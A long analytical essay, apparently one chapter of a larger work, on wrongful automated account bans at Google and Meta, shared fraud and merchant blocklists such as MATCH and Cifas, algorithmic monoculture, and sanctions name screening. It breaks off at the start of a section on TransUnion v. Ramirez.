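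Google blamed the mistake on automated systems that look for signs of hijacking or abuse, much as a bank watches for fraudulent access. It said the mistake had nothing to do with the use of AI. According to Faisal, Noah attributed it to leaving the account unused for a long time and then activating a trial.

When an old account suddenly becomes active, a thief may have taken it over, someone may have started using one of a batch of fake accounts, or, as here, the owner may have come back. Google can close a fake account without harming anyone, but a hijacked account has a real owner who needs it back. Before suspending the account, Google could ask for a phone check, which would often distinguish a returning owner from the other two cases.

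Under Google's gentler policy for misuse of its AI products, someone who breaks Antigravity's rules, for instance by routing its login through other companies' coding tools, can expect a warning and the loss of one app. The policy did not help Noah, because Google did not suspect him of such misuse. A person who has done nothing wrong can still lose everything because of an error in the security system.

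There is a reasonable argument for letting security systems act on the whole account. A thief who takes over a YouTube account needs to publish something, which YouTube can prevent, but a thief in a mailbox may only need to read a password-reset email. Locking the account until the owner proves their identity would stop that, while pausing a few features would not. The lock need not last long if the proof is easy to give. Google responded by expanding text-message verification from December 1 so that more people could lift such suspensions themselves. This is probably the most useful change it could make quickly, though it does little for someone who has lost their phone number.

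Google also said it had not deleted any of Noah's data. Some users on X disputed its wider reassurance, saying in unconfirmed reports that their files and emails were missing when they regained access to suspended accounts.

### How companies link accounts

The notice to Noah was based partly on a supposed connection with other accounts. Companies can link accounts through devices, cards, addresses, internet connections and recovery details, but some of these links are much stronger evidence than others. Two accounts with the same recovery phone number probably belong to one person or a close family, whereas hundreds of students may share a university's internet connection, and a second-hand phone can link two strangers.

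A company may use a link to conclude that two accounts have the same owner. If it has banned the person, extending the ban to their other accounts is reasonable, since they could otherwise keep using the service. A company may also treat a link as a reason to suspect that the second account is breaking the rules, whoever owns it. That inference is weaker, because many honest people live or work with someone dishonest.

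The published rules use links in both ways:

- Google may disable the "affiliated accounts" of a person or organisation under sanctions. It also forbids using several accounts to break its policies, but allows ordinary combinations such as a personal account and a work account.
- Besides stopping earnings on related accounts, which Google may make permanent after severe violations, YouTube closes further channels under its circumvention policy, which deals with attempts to get around a ban. PPC Land reports that a pilot programme launched in October 2025 lets some creators ask for a new channel a year after losing theirs.
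- After finding child abuse material, Google may apply extra detection to "related accounts", which is a much milder response to a link than closing them.

In the bullseye case, Meta disabled other accounts it had linked to the same user, two of which had also targeted the journalist. Disabling linked accounts was less justified in the cases some people described when they wrote to the Oversight Board about their own bans. They said they had opened new accounts to pay for Meta's customer support, and Meta then disabled those accounts because banned users may not create new ones.

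Google does not define "related" or "affiliated" in these rules. It has good reason to keep the details private, since a fraudster who knew them would buy a new phone and card. But an honest user then has no way to know that lending a tablet to a cousin might matter.

### Counting one household twice

A service can use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, to calculate how suspicious a link makes an account. Suppose that one account in 1,000 is abusive, so the odds that any given account is abusive are 1 to 999. Suppose also that abusive accounts are 50 times as likely as honest ones to share an address with a banned account. Sharing such an address raises an account's odds of being abusive to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%.

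The company then finds that the account has also used the banned person's tablet, and that this kind of link is also 50 times as common among abusive accounts as among honest ones. Multiplying the odds by 50 again gives 2,500 to 999, or a probability of about 71%. This is correct only if the two links are independent, meaning that having the first does not make the second more likely among honest accounts or among abusive ones.

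Links within a household are far from independent. People who live at the same address often share a tablet, so a shared tablet adds almost no information once the company knows about the address. The multiplier for the second link should therefore be about 1, which leaves the probability near 5%. If the company instead multiplied by 50 for the tablet and again for a shared card, the probability would reach 99.2%, enough to pass even a 95% threshold. Yet the only evidence would be that the account's owner lives with someone the company once banned.

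To avoid the error, the company should measure how much evidence the second link adds among accounts that already have the first. If, among accounts that share an address, a shared tablet is only twice as common for abusers as for other users, the odds of abuse are 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. A simpler method is to group addresses, home internet connections and family devices together and count only the strongest link. This will sometimes be too lenient, because fraud gangs also share rooms and phones. The number of accounts on a device may help to tell gangs from families, since a family's tablet is more likely to have four accounts than 200.

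Bans based on links can also produce misleading evidence for further bans. If a company bans a woman because of her brother's account, a cousin linked to both of them is now linked to two banned people, though only the brother broke a rule. A company can prevent this by counting only links to accounts it banned for their own conduct.

If a flag has a 5% chance of being right, the table above would justify an extra check and barely justify a short pause of some features. Closing the account would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

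### Meta's wrongful bans

Some of Meta's mistakes are well established because Meta admitted them. In June 2025, administrators of thousands of Facebook groups on topics like saving money, parenting and gaming reported bans, with notices that mentioned nudity or terrorism. ARY News' *Facebook groups report mass bans after Meta technical error* (2025) quotes Stone as confirming a "technical error" that had affected some groups. Meta denied having a wider problem, according to TechRound.

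That same month, Meta disabled the Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts of David, from Aberdeen. Arise News lists him among users Meta's systems had flagged under its child protection rules. He told reporters he was distressed at "having an accusation like that over my head". Meta rejected his appeal. When journalists raised his case about a month after the ban, Meta restored his account within hours and wrote, "We're sorry that we got this wrong."

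As with No Kings, Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on a Florida Senate candidate and on the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, in autumn 2026. The Brazilian case remains disputed. Lula's campaign alleged that Meta had favoured his opponent, and Wallace cites a newspaper report of internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were more restricted. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally. It told Brazil's electoral court that its measures included a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts, so quick review is evidently possible, at least for a small number of accounts under court scrutiny.

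Many other cases rest on what users have said. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025, often because Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual abuse. In September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts, one for her dog. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on Canadian news reports, adds that Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. If she did nothing wrong, as she says, Meta extended one error to three accounts, but it has not said how it connected them.

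*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises cases from The New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent Meta her identity documents and wrote to its employees on LinkedIn, without success until the newspaper intervened. An influencer regained an account, lost it again days later over copyright, and then regained it a second time.

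Rodney's case is hard to classify as a correct detection or an error, because the material may really have been on her accounts even though the accusation against her was wrong. YouTube's pause is meant to prevent such cases by stopping a thief from posting while someone checks who controls the account.

The restored accounts are fairly good evidence of mistakes, though a company might also restore an account to avoid bad publicity. The complaints are weaker evidence. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals, up from about 27,000 the year before, but some may have deserved their bans and others may never have had one. Still, the complaints are consistent. The Oversight Board received more than 750 usable comments on its first account case. Many came from people Meta had accused of posting child exploitation content, who said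 they had never posted anything like it. In a statement quoted by CHOICE, an Australian consumer group, Meta acknowledged that its systems were "making too many mistakes".

### The missing error rates

Meta answers such complaints by saying that its new AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. It also told The New York Times that its older tools, not the new ones, had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. By June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Some employees warned that the change was too fast and had too little oversight, according to Wallace.

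The 13% figure compares the new systems with human reviewers, so their actual error rate depends on how often the reviewers are wrong. If reviewers make mistakes in 10% of cases, the AI makes them in 8.7%, or 87,000 per million decisions. If the human rate is 1%, the AI makes 8,700 mistakes per million. The figure also combines decisions of very different importance, so a system could make fewer mistakes overall by handling rude comments better while wrongly closing more accounts.

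Oversight Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Most are probably fakes that nobody misses. But if Meta disabled two billion accounts and one in 10,000 was a mistake, 200,000 people would lose accounts they should have kept.

In responding to these cases, neither Meta nor Google has said what share of honest accounts it wrongly closes each year, or what share of its closures are mistakes. Both numbers are needed to judge the cases. Google calls its false positives rare but gives no figure. Neither company has said how often it links the wrong accounts, or how its error rate for closures compares with its error rate for milder actions. The Oversight Board has asked platforms to publish detailed reports on the accounts they disable.

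Successful appeals undercount a company's mistakes, because some people cannot appeal and others lose appeals they should have won. If a company wrongly closes 1,000 accounts, half the owners never manage to file an appeal, and half of the others lose, the company will count 250 mistakes. Making appeals harder would lower that count further. A company can better estimate its error rate by having experienced reviewers examine a random sample of closed accounts with all the available context, whether or not the owners appealed.

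The case of Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, shows why context matters when acting on a flag. Russo uploaded an AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained child sexual abuse material, and Google suspended his accounts for what it called "a severe violation". 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that the dataset was widely used, that a number of academic papers cited it, and that it came from an academic file-sharing site. Russo reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he was locked out for months and described the ban as "devastating".

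The removal supports Russo's story and suggests that Google's software was right about the files. Google finds known images by comparing digital fingerprints and uses AI to look for new ones. Its staff review all newly identified material before acting, but Google does not promise this for known images. It may then look at the surrounding content and other information about the account before choosing between a warning, a restriction on some products, and closure. If Google looked at the surrounding content in Russo's case, the other files in the dataset should have been a strong hint that he was not a collector. Google could have removed the images and blocked the folder while someone asked him where it came from.

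Because the software identified the images correctly, Russo's case would count as a success in an error rate for image detection and as a mistake only in an error rate for closed accounts.

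## Passing a decision to other companies

A company that acts against a customer may report the action to other companies, directly or through a shared database. The harm from a mistaken report depends on who reads it, how they respond, how long it stays on record and who can withdraw it. Companies write all the records described here, unlike sanctions lists, which governments write.

### Messages from identity providers

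An app that lets people sign in with a Google or Apple account may keep them signed in for weeks, during which the account could be stolen or closed. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, approved three final specifications for alerting other services to such changes (OpenID Foundation, 2025). The first, the Shared Signals Framework, sets out how a sender and a receiver open a stream of messages. The second covers changes during a session, such as when an employee's laptop no longer meets security rules. The third, Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC), covers changes to the account itself. Companies including Apple, IBM and Okta have adopted these protocols.

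RISC is meant to stop a thief who has taken over one account from using it to get into others, and to help companies coordinate when they restore accounts, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group*. Suppose Google disables the account that a woman uses to sign in to a design tool:

1. Google writes a short signed message. It names the sender and the intended receiver, gives the time and a unique message number, identifies the woman's account by a code, and states the event, "account disabled".
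2. Google may add a reason. Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0*, allow two: "hijacking" and "bulk-account", which presumably means one of many accounts created together.
3. The design tool checks the signature, confirms receipt and decides what to do. The specification leaves this decision entirely to the receiver.
4. If Google restores the account, it can send an "account enabled" message, which has no field for a reason.

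Many of the cases described so far fit neither of the two reasons. For an account closed over a photo or an unfinished identity check, the sender would have to leave the reason out. The receiver also cannot tell from the "enabled" message whether the owner has recovered the account from a thief or Google had made a mistake.

Google's own service based on RISC is called Cross-Account Protection. Google's *Protect user accounts with Cross-Account Protection* tells developers how to respond:

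| Message | What the app should do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled, "hijacking" | End the user's open sessions | Required |
| Disabled, "bulk-account" | Examine the user's activity and decide on any action | Suggested |
| Disabled, no reason | Turn off Google sign-in and recovery through the Google email address, and offer another way to sign in | Suggested |
| Enabled | Turn both back on | Suggested |

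None of these responses closes the user's account with the app, and most are sensible. But the required response, ending every session, signs out the owner as well as the thief, and the owner may have had no other way in. An app that does this should therefore offer another way to sign in, as Google suggests when it gives no reason.

Apps can also miss messages. Google tries to deliver each one only a limited number of times, and it does not store messages for an app that has switched off its stream. An app that receives "disabled" but misses the later "enabled" could block an innocent person indefinitely. The easiest protection is to let the user try Google sign-in again, since a successful sign-in shows that the account works.

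These messages go only to apps the person has connected to the account. Google shows users which of their connected apps take part, and a user can stop the messages by removing an app's access. RISC recommends letting people opt out, with a delay so that a hijacker can't do so immediately.

### Terminated merchants

Merchant databases spread a decision much further, to companies the customer has never dealt with. Mastercard's is called MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants), and Visa's is the Visa Merchant Screening Service (VMSS). Both list businesses that acquirers have stopped serving.

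Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires an acquirer to list a merchant within five calendar days of deciding to end the relationship, if it has reason to believe that one of a set of conditions applies. These include illegal transactions, excessive fraud, insolvency, breaches of card-data security rules, and too many chargebacks, which are payments that the customer's bank reverses after a dispute. The duty also applies when the merchant ends the relationship. *Terminated merchant files*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe for its users, gives the deadline as one business day.

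A record contains the business's name, address, phone number, tax number and website, similar details about its owners, the opening and closing dates, and a reason code. It can name up to five owners, so a business they open later can also produce a match. MATCH reports a possible match if one item agrees, such as a phone number or an owner's full name. It also matches words that sound alike, such as "Easy" and "EZ", and spelling variants such as "Lee", "Li" and "Leigh". This makes it harder for a dishonest owner to return under a slightly different name, but it also flags unrelated applicants. The acquirer has to confirm that a result concerns the applicant.

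Every acquirer must search MATCH before signing a merchant, but Mastercard's manual explicitly allows it to accept one that is listed. According to Stripe, most processors reject listed businesses and owners automatically. Acquirers have an incentive to reject them, because Mastercard can penalise an acquirer for failing to search or failing to list, but nobody penalises it for turning away an honest shop. When a company lists a merchant, MATCH also alerts other acquirers that searched for that merchant within the past year. A shop that has already found a new processor may therefore lose that one too.

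A business can be listed on MATCH without anyone having been dishonest. In Stripe's example, a business has 125 Mastercard sales and six chargebacks totalling $6,250 in one month. Its chargeback rate of 4.8% qualifies it for listing if its acquirer drops it, even if it later wins the disputes. Stripe gives the threshold as 1% of sales in a month, whereas Mastercard's 2025 manual gives 1.5%, with chargebacks counted over three months. Both also require at least $5,000 in chargebacks. Visa's threshold is 1,000 disputes and 1.8% of sales in a month, and it applies only if the merchant has not adequately fixed the problem. The business in the example has far too few disputes to meet Visa's threshold, but a MATCH listing alone is usually enough for a processor to refuse it.

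Records in both databases last five years. Mastercard removes one early only if the acquirer reports that it made the listing in error, or if a merchant listed for poor card-data security has since met the standard. In the second case, the merchant may apply directly if its acquirer will not. A shop listed for chargebacks must wait the full five years even if it has fixed the problem. According to Stripe, VMSS is stricter because the bank that made the listing can change or delete it only if it was a mistake.

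So usually only the acquirer that made the decision can admit it was wrong. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, describes a well-known merchant caught up in a public controversy and listed for "fraud", although there had been no fraud or other illegal activity. The acquirer eventually withdrew the listing and acknowledged that it had dropped the merchant purely to protect its own reputation. Mastercard forbids acquirers to use MATCH, or threaten to use it, to collect minor debts, which suggests that some had considered doing this.

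### Fraud records about consumers

The UK's largest shared database of suspected fraud is the National Fraud Database, run by Cifas, a non-profit whose members include most banks, credit providers and telecoms companies. Members must contribute their own cases to search everyone else's. A record can include a person's name, address, date of birth, contact details, employment and devices, and lasts up to six years.

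Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* set the standard of proof a member must meet to file a case. The member must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime. Its evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous", and the conduct must fit one of the database's case types. The member must also have refused or ended a product because of the fraud, unless it had to provide the product or the person had already received the full benefit. This last rule keeps mere suspicions out of the database, and it means that nearly everyone with a fraud record has already had at least one service refused or ended.

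Cifas' *Information for Consumers* says that a member that finds a record "must not simply reject an application" and has to investigate further. On paper, this is stronger protection than MATCH gives. But the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* says that people with mistaken records may lose their bank account, be unable to open another, or have a mortgage application rejected. The Ombudsman, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, asks the bank that filed the record to explain why it thought the customer knowingly took part in the fraud.

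Cifas also holds records about innocent people. The database includes victims of identity theft so that members take extra care with applications in their names, and members must clearly distinguish victims from suspects. Sometimes only a person's phone number or email address appears in somebody else's case. Cifas suggests that the person contact the company that recorded it to make sure it isn't counting against them.

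Anyone can ask Cifas for a free copy of their records, which names the company that filed each one. That company reviews a complaint first, and Cifas will then review it independently if the person is still dissatisfied. A correction may also have to reach TransUnion, a credit reference agency that holds Cifas data.

In the United States, ChexSystems and Early Warning Services do similar work for bank accounts. Banks report accounts closed over unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud, and other banks check these reports when someone applies for an account. ChexSystems generally keeps a record for five years. Early Warning Services, which is owned by a group of large banks and also runs the payment network Zelle, may keep one for seven years. The bank that made a report can correct or withdraw it. Each bank decides whom to refuse, and its policy matters because the same database may list both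 a customer who left an $80 overdraft unpaid and people who passed forged cheques.

### Signals between platforms

Online platforms share information about abuse too. The best-known exchange is probably Lantern, announced in November 2023 by the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation. A participating company that finds an offender can share signals such as an email address, username, web link or the digital fingerprint of an image. Offenders often contact a child on one platform and then move the child to another, so each company may see only a part that looks harmless.

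The Tech Coalition describes signals as clues, not proof, and expects each company to investigate under its own rules before acting. In the pilot of its Lantern program, the file-storage company Mega shared links it had removed. Meta used those links to start its own investigation and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Facebook pages and Instagram accounts.

Those removals show how much one company's finding can help another, but not how many removals were correct. Even a correct signal may leave out context. A platform that received an image fingerprint from Mark Russo's dataset, along with his email address, would not learn that he had downloaded the dataset from an academic site. Lantern does not appear to offer a report, as Cifas does, that people could request to find out why an account was closed. The company that supplied a wrong signal is the obvious one to withdraw it, but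 each platform that acted on it would still have to reconsider its own decision.

### Five mistakes or one

Suppose five banks each wrongly reject 2% of honest applicants. If the banks make their mistakes independently, an honest person who applies to all five has about a 3 in a billion chance (0.02⁵) of being rejected by every one. If all five instead reject everyone on the same list, and that list wrongly includes 2% of honest people, the chance is 1 in 50.

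| Banks that reject a person | Independent mistakes | One shared list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 903,921 people | 980,000 people |
| One | 92,237 | 0 |
| Two | 3,765 | 0 |
| Three | 77 | 0 |
| Four | about 1 | 0 |
| All five | almost certainly 0 | 20,000 |

The banks make 100,000 wrongful rejections in either case, an average of 0.1 per person. The shared list affects fewer people, 20,000 instead of about 96,000, but those 20,000 cannot get an account at any of the five banks. Nearly all of the 96,000 can get one by trying another bank. No single bank would notice the difference, because its own error rate is 2% in both columns.

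A shared list can make total exclusion much more common even if it causes only a small share of each bank's mistakes. If each of five banks wrongly rejects one honest person in 50, and the list causes a twentieth of those rejections, then the list wrongly includes one honest person in 1,000. All five banks reject that person, so total exclusion is about 300,000 times as common as it would be if the banks' mistakes were independent.

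The calculation also assumes that the list has a fixed number of errors, but every member of a database such as MATCH or Cifas can add new ones. Suppose each bank independently rejects 2% of honest applicants by mistake, adds everyone it rejects to the list, and rejects anyone already on it. An honest person who applies to the five banks in turn has a 9.6% chance of ending up on the list, because one mistake by any bank is enough. The average number of wrongful rejections per person almost triples, from 0.1 to 0.29. If the banks listed only a tenth of their rejections, chosen without regard to whether they were right, about 1% of honest applicants would end up on the list. A good standard of proof should reduce that share further, because it would keep out more of the mistaken rejections than the correct ones.

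How banks respond to a match matters just as much. Suppose that 2% of honest people are on the list, but each of five banks investigates its matches and clears 80% of those listed by mistake. If the investigations are independent, the chance that all five reject an honest person is about 6 in a million, compared with 1 in 50 if they reject every match. Banks can achieve this only by looking at fresh evidence. If all five read the same entry and phone the same fraud department, they will probably reach the same wrong answer.

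### Research on shared algorithms

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in hiring, where many employers buy screening software from the same few vendors. They use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than what any one firm would use alone. When two firms rank candidates independently, one may spot a good candidate the other missed, which cannot happen if they share a ranking.

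According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Creel and Hellman objected that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair to them even if the system is accurate overall. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues used the term "outcome homogenisation" for the extent to which the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In their tests, training systems on the same data reliably made results more alike, but building them on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) then found that commercial image, speech and text systems often failed on the same inputs, and that improvements to one system rarely helped the people whom all the others had failed.

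The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4 million job applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Pymetrics used 555 models to cover 1,746 positions and reused an applicant's stored game results for up to 330 days. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of about 42% would give roughly 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, which is also more than chance would predict.

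The researchers then ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But in a simulation of people applying to a realistic range of jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies that did not all use the same screening vendor. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The two datasets differ in other ways, including the kinds of jobs, so the vendor may not explain the whole gap. The study also doesn't measure how many rejections were mistakes, and some of the people rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates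 for the jobs they chose.

Companies that buy from different vendors may still reject the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Something similar could well happen when banks and platforms use different language models to review fraud, though the experiment did not test this.

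*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether several firms with one shared dataset can train models that are each accurate but rarely all fail on the same person. If a mistake comes from chance in the training process, retraining with different random choices can help, and under certain conditions the risk that every model fails shrinks exponentially with the number of models. Retraining does little if the mistake comes from the data. For example, if a dataset happens to include nobody from a small group of qualified people, every model trained on it may reject them. Only more data reliably fixes this, and each further tenfold cut in the risk takes roughly the same amount of additional data.

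If a Cifas or MATCH entry is false, banks whose models give it heavy weight will tend to make the same mistake about the customer, even if those models are otherwise quite different.

### When sharing is worth the risk

If companies don't share their decisions, a fraudster refused by one can try the next. Suppose each of five banks has a 60% chance of catching him. If the banks work separately, he will get into two of them on average, and the chance that all five stop him is 8%. If the first bank to catch him warns the rest, and they all refuse him, the average falls to 0.66. Sharing also protects victims of identity theft, whose details a thief could otherwise use at one company after another.

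Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a broader defence of shared systems. Their main point about exclusion is that if 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm, although sharing changes which ten. They also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

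The argument about numbers assumes a fixed number of places, which most of the systems in this section do not have. A bank can open as many current accounts as it likes, so refusing one honest customer does not make room for another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm takes anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, separate algorithms will let in more people than a shared one. They set this case aside because in hiring it would require more jobs. In banking, card processing and online accounts, it is the normal case, so the critics are right that a shared mistake increases the number of honest people left without any provider.

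Hedden and Raghavan make a stronger case about accuracy. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates whose quality each firm could only estimate. The firms chose worst when they all shared a single estimate, better when each relied on its own, and best when they pooled their estimates and all used the average.

Most fraud databases, however, pool information much more crudely. They collect only bad reports, so one acquirer's complaint can outweigh ten years of trouble-free trading with another. They would come closer to the simulation's best case if members also recorded good conduct, or at least described what had happened ("six disputes in March, all over late deliveries") so that readers could judge for themselves. But this would circulate more personal information.

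Shared refusals also make mistakes harder to discover. If everyone passes over the same option, nobody learns that it was a good one, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. A merchant that no processor will accept cannot build a record of honest sales, and its lack of later success may seem to confirm that the listing was right. To find such mistakes, some firms could accept a few listed customers with low limits and see how they behave. Each firm would rather a competitor took the risk, so a card network or regulator might have to arrange these trials.

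The burden may also fall unevenly. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that outcomes become more efficient when decision-makers agree more, but that inequality between groups may grow if decision-makers agree more about some groups than about others. This could happen, for example, if banks have only shared databases to go on for recent immigrants but years of their own records on everyone else.

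A company should therefore be more certain before it files a record than before it refuses a customer. The formula from the previous section, *C* / (*C* + *H*), shows roughly how much more. Suppose a refusal costs an honest person $500 in delay and trouble, and would stop a $500 fraud. The bank can reasonably refuse if it is more than 50% sure. Now suppose that filing a record would shut an honest person out of all the other banks, at a cost of $20,000. A fraudster would otherwise have got into 1.6 of the other four banks on average, so filing prevents another $800 of fraud. The bank should then be about 96% sure before it files. If the other banks investigated each match properly and the expected cost to an honest person fell to $1,000, the required certainty would drop to about 56%, provided that they still caught the fraudsters.

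## Screening customers against sanctions lists

Governments also write sanctions lists that thousands of companies share. A firm bound by one of these lists has much less freedom than a bank that finds a match in a fraud database. Once the firm confirms that a customer is the person on the list, it must stop serving them, whatever it thinks of the case. Most of the work therefore goes into deciding whether the customer is that person.

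The list with the widest reach is probably the US list of "Specially Designated Nationals", which the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, maintains. Screening against it has six steps:

1. The firm downloads the list and keeps its copy current. On October 9, 2026, OFAC added the International Criminal Court (ICC) and removed a woman from Myanmar, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office* (2026). A bank using the previous day's copy would have missed the court and gone on blocking the woman.
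2. Software compares the names of customers, and of both parties to each payment, with every name and alias on the list, allowing for differences in spelling.
3. For each near-match, an employee or another program compares further details. The entry for Tomoko Akane, the ICC's president, gives her birth date as June 28, 1956, and her birthplace as Aichi, as OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026) shows. A Tomoko Akane born in 1990 is someone else.
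4. If the customer is a company, the firm finds out who owns it.
5. If the match holds, the firm blocks or rejects the transaction.
6. The firm reports to OFAC within ten business days and keeps its records, for ten years under a rule that took effect in March 2025.

When a firm blocks a payment, it holds the money where the owner can't use it and isn't allowed to send it back. When it rejects a payment, the money stays with the sender. US rules call for rejection when a payment is illegal but no listed person has an interest in it, such as a payment for goods from an embargoed country. The difference matters to someone who merely shares a listed person's name, because the sender can try another bank after a rejection, while blocked money usually stays where it is until someone corrects the match or OFAC releases it.

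Step 4 is necessary because US sanctions on a person extend to any company that person owns at least 50% of, even if the company's name is not on the list. When OFAC sanctioned Akane and one other person in August 2026, it gave firms a month to end their dealings with the two and with entities in which they held "a 50 percent or greater interest", according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Listed people's stakes add up, so two people with 25% each are enough. Indirect ownership also counts. If a listed woman owns half of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of a shop, firms must block the shop, although her share of it is only a quarter. If she owned 49% of the holding company, firms would not have to block the shop, even if she ran both businesses. European and British rules also consider who controls a company.

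### One name in four spellings

Suppose a government puts Aleksei Morenko, an invented man born on March 14, 1971, on its sanctions list. Cyrillic names have several accepted spellings in Latin letters, and Morenko has opened four accounts at one large bank, each under a different spelling. The bank's software counts how many letters it would have to add, remove or replace to turn a customer's name into the listed one. The numbers of innocent customers below are illustrative.

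| Letter changes allowed | Spelling this adds | Morenko's accounts found | Innocent customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aleksei Morenko | 1 of 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 | Aleksey Morenko | 2 of 4 | 18 | 10% |
| 2 | Alexei Morenko | 3 of 4 | 72 | 4% |
| 3 | Alexey Morenko | 4 of 4 | 246 | 1.6% |

Each looser matching rule finds another of Morenko's accounts but also flags people with other names. Allowing a one-letter change flags anyone called Aleksei Marenko. Allowing three such changes also flags anyone called Aleksei Marchenko, and Marchenko is a common surname. An exact match flags few innocent people but misses three of Morenko's four accounts.

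Checking birth dates removes most of this trade-off. If the 246 innocent customers' birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, each customer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of sharing Morenko's exact birthday, so the check will almost certainly clear them all. If the list gives only the year 1971, about four will remain, or about 12 if the bank also allows for an error of a year either way. A loose name search followed by a birth-date check finds all four accounts and inconveniences hardly anyone, while a strict name search with no further check misses three accounts and still flags three innocent people.

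This works only if the bank has the birth date and Morenko gave his real one. A bank knows its own customers' birth dates, but a payment from elsewhere may arrive with just a name and address. Addresses are weaker evidence, since people move and the list may be out of date, so the bank may have to hold the payment while it asks the sender's bank for more information.

Allowing a fixed number of letter changes also produces more false matches for short names. Three changes leave most of a 14-letter name intact but could turn "Li Na" into a large share of all short names. Software therefore usually requires a percentage of the letters to match, and may also compare how names sound or reverse their order. Even so, people from places where many share a few surnames will have more namesakes on the list and will spend more time proving who they are.

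### Why firms block when they are unsure

US sanctions law imposes strict liability for civil penalties, so a firm can owe a penalty even if it did not know it was dealing with a listed person. In 2025 the maximum penalty under the main statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), was about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger. The same statute protects firms from lawsuits over what they do in good faith to comply with it, so a firm that blocks the wrong person usually risks only a complaint.

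The formula *C* / (*C* + *H*) from the section on flags shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose a bank expects that serving a listed person by mistake would cost it $50,000 on average, allowing for the chance that nobody notices, and that losing a customer would cost it $200. The bank gains by turning away anyone with more than a 0.4% chance of being on the list. An account flagged by the loosest search above has a 1.6% chance, so the bank gains by turning away all 250 flagged accounts, although 246 of them belong to innocent people. If the bank also counted a loss of $9,500 to each innocent customer, it would need to be about 16% sure, and would have to check birth dates before acting.

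OFAC takes a firm's conduct into account. In October 2026 Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, which arranges cross-border shipments, agreed to pay $175,015 over ten apparent violations, according to OFAC. Pegasus had helped to import a machine supplied by a listed company, and for six months it failed to answer an OFAC subpoena in full. OFAC classed the conduct as non-egregious, and six of the ten apparent violations concerned reporting and procedure rather than dealings with the supplier. Keeping careful records therefore puts a firm in a better position.

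There is a reasonable case for strict liability. If firms were liable only for what they knew, they would be better off not checking their customers, and sanctions would catch only people dealing with the most diligent banks. But strict liability gives firms more reason to screen widely than to clear innocent customers. This imbalance should matter least when a birth date can show within seconds that a customer is not the listed person, and most when identifying details are missing or the customer is worth little to the firm.

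### TransUnion v. Ramirez

The credit reference agency TransUnion sold businesses a product that skipped the third step. For an extra fee, it added an alert to a credit report if the person's name was a "potential match" for one on OFAC's list. Midpage, a legal research service, notes that the software compared only first and last names, which produced many false positives.

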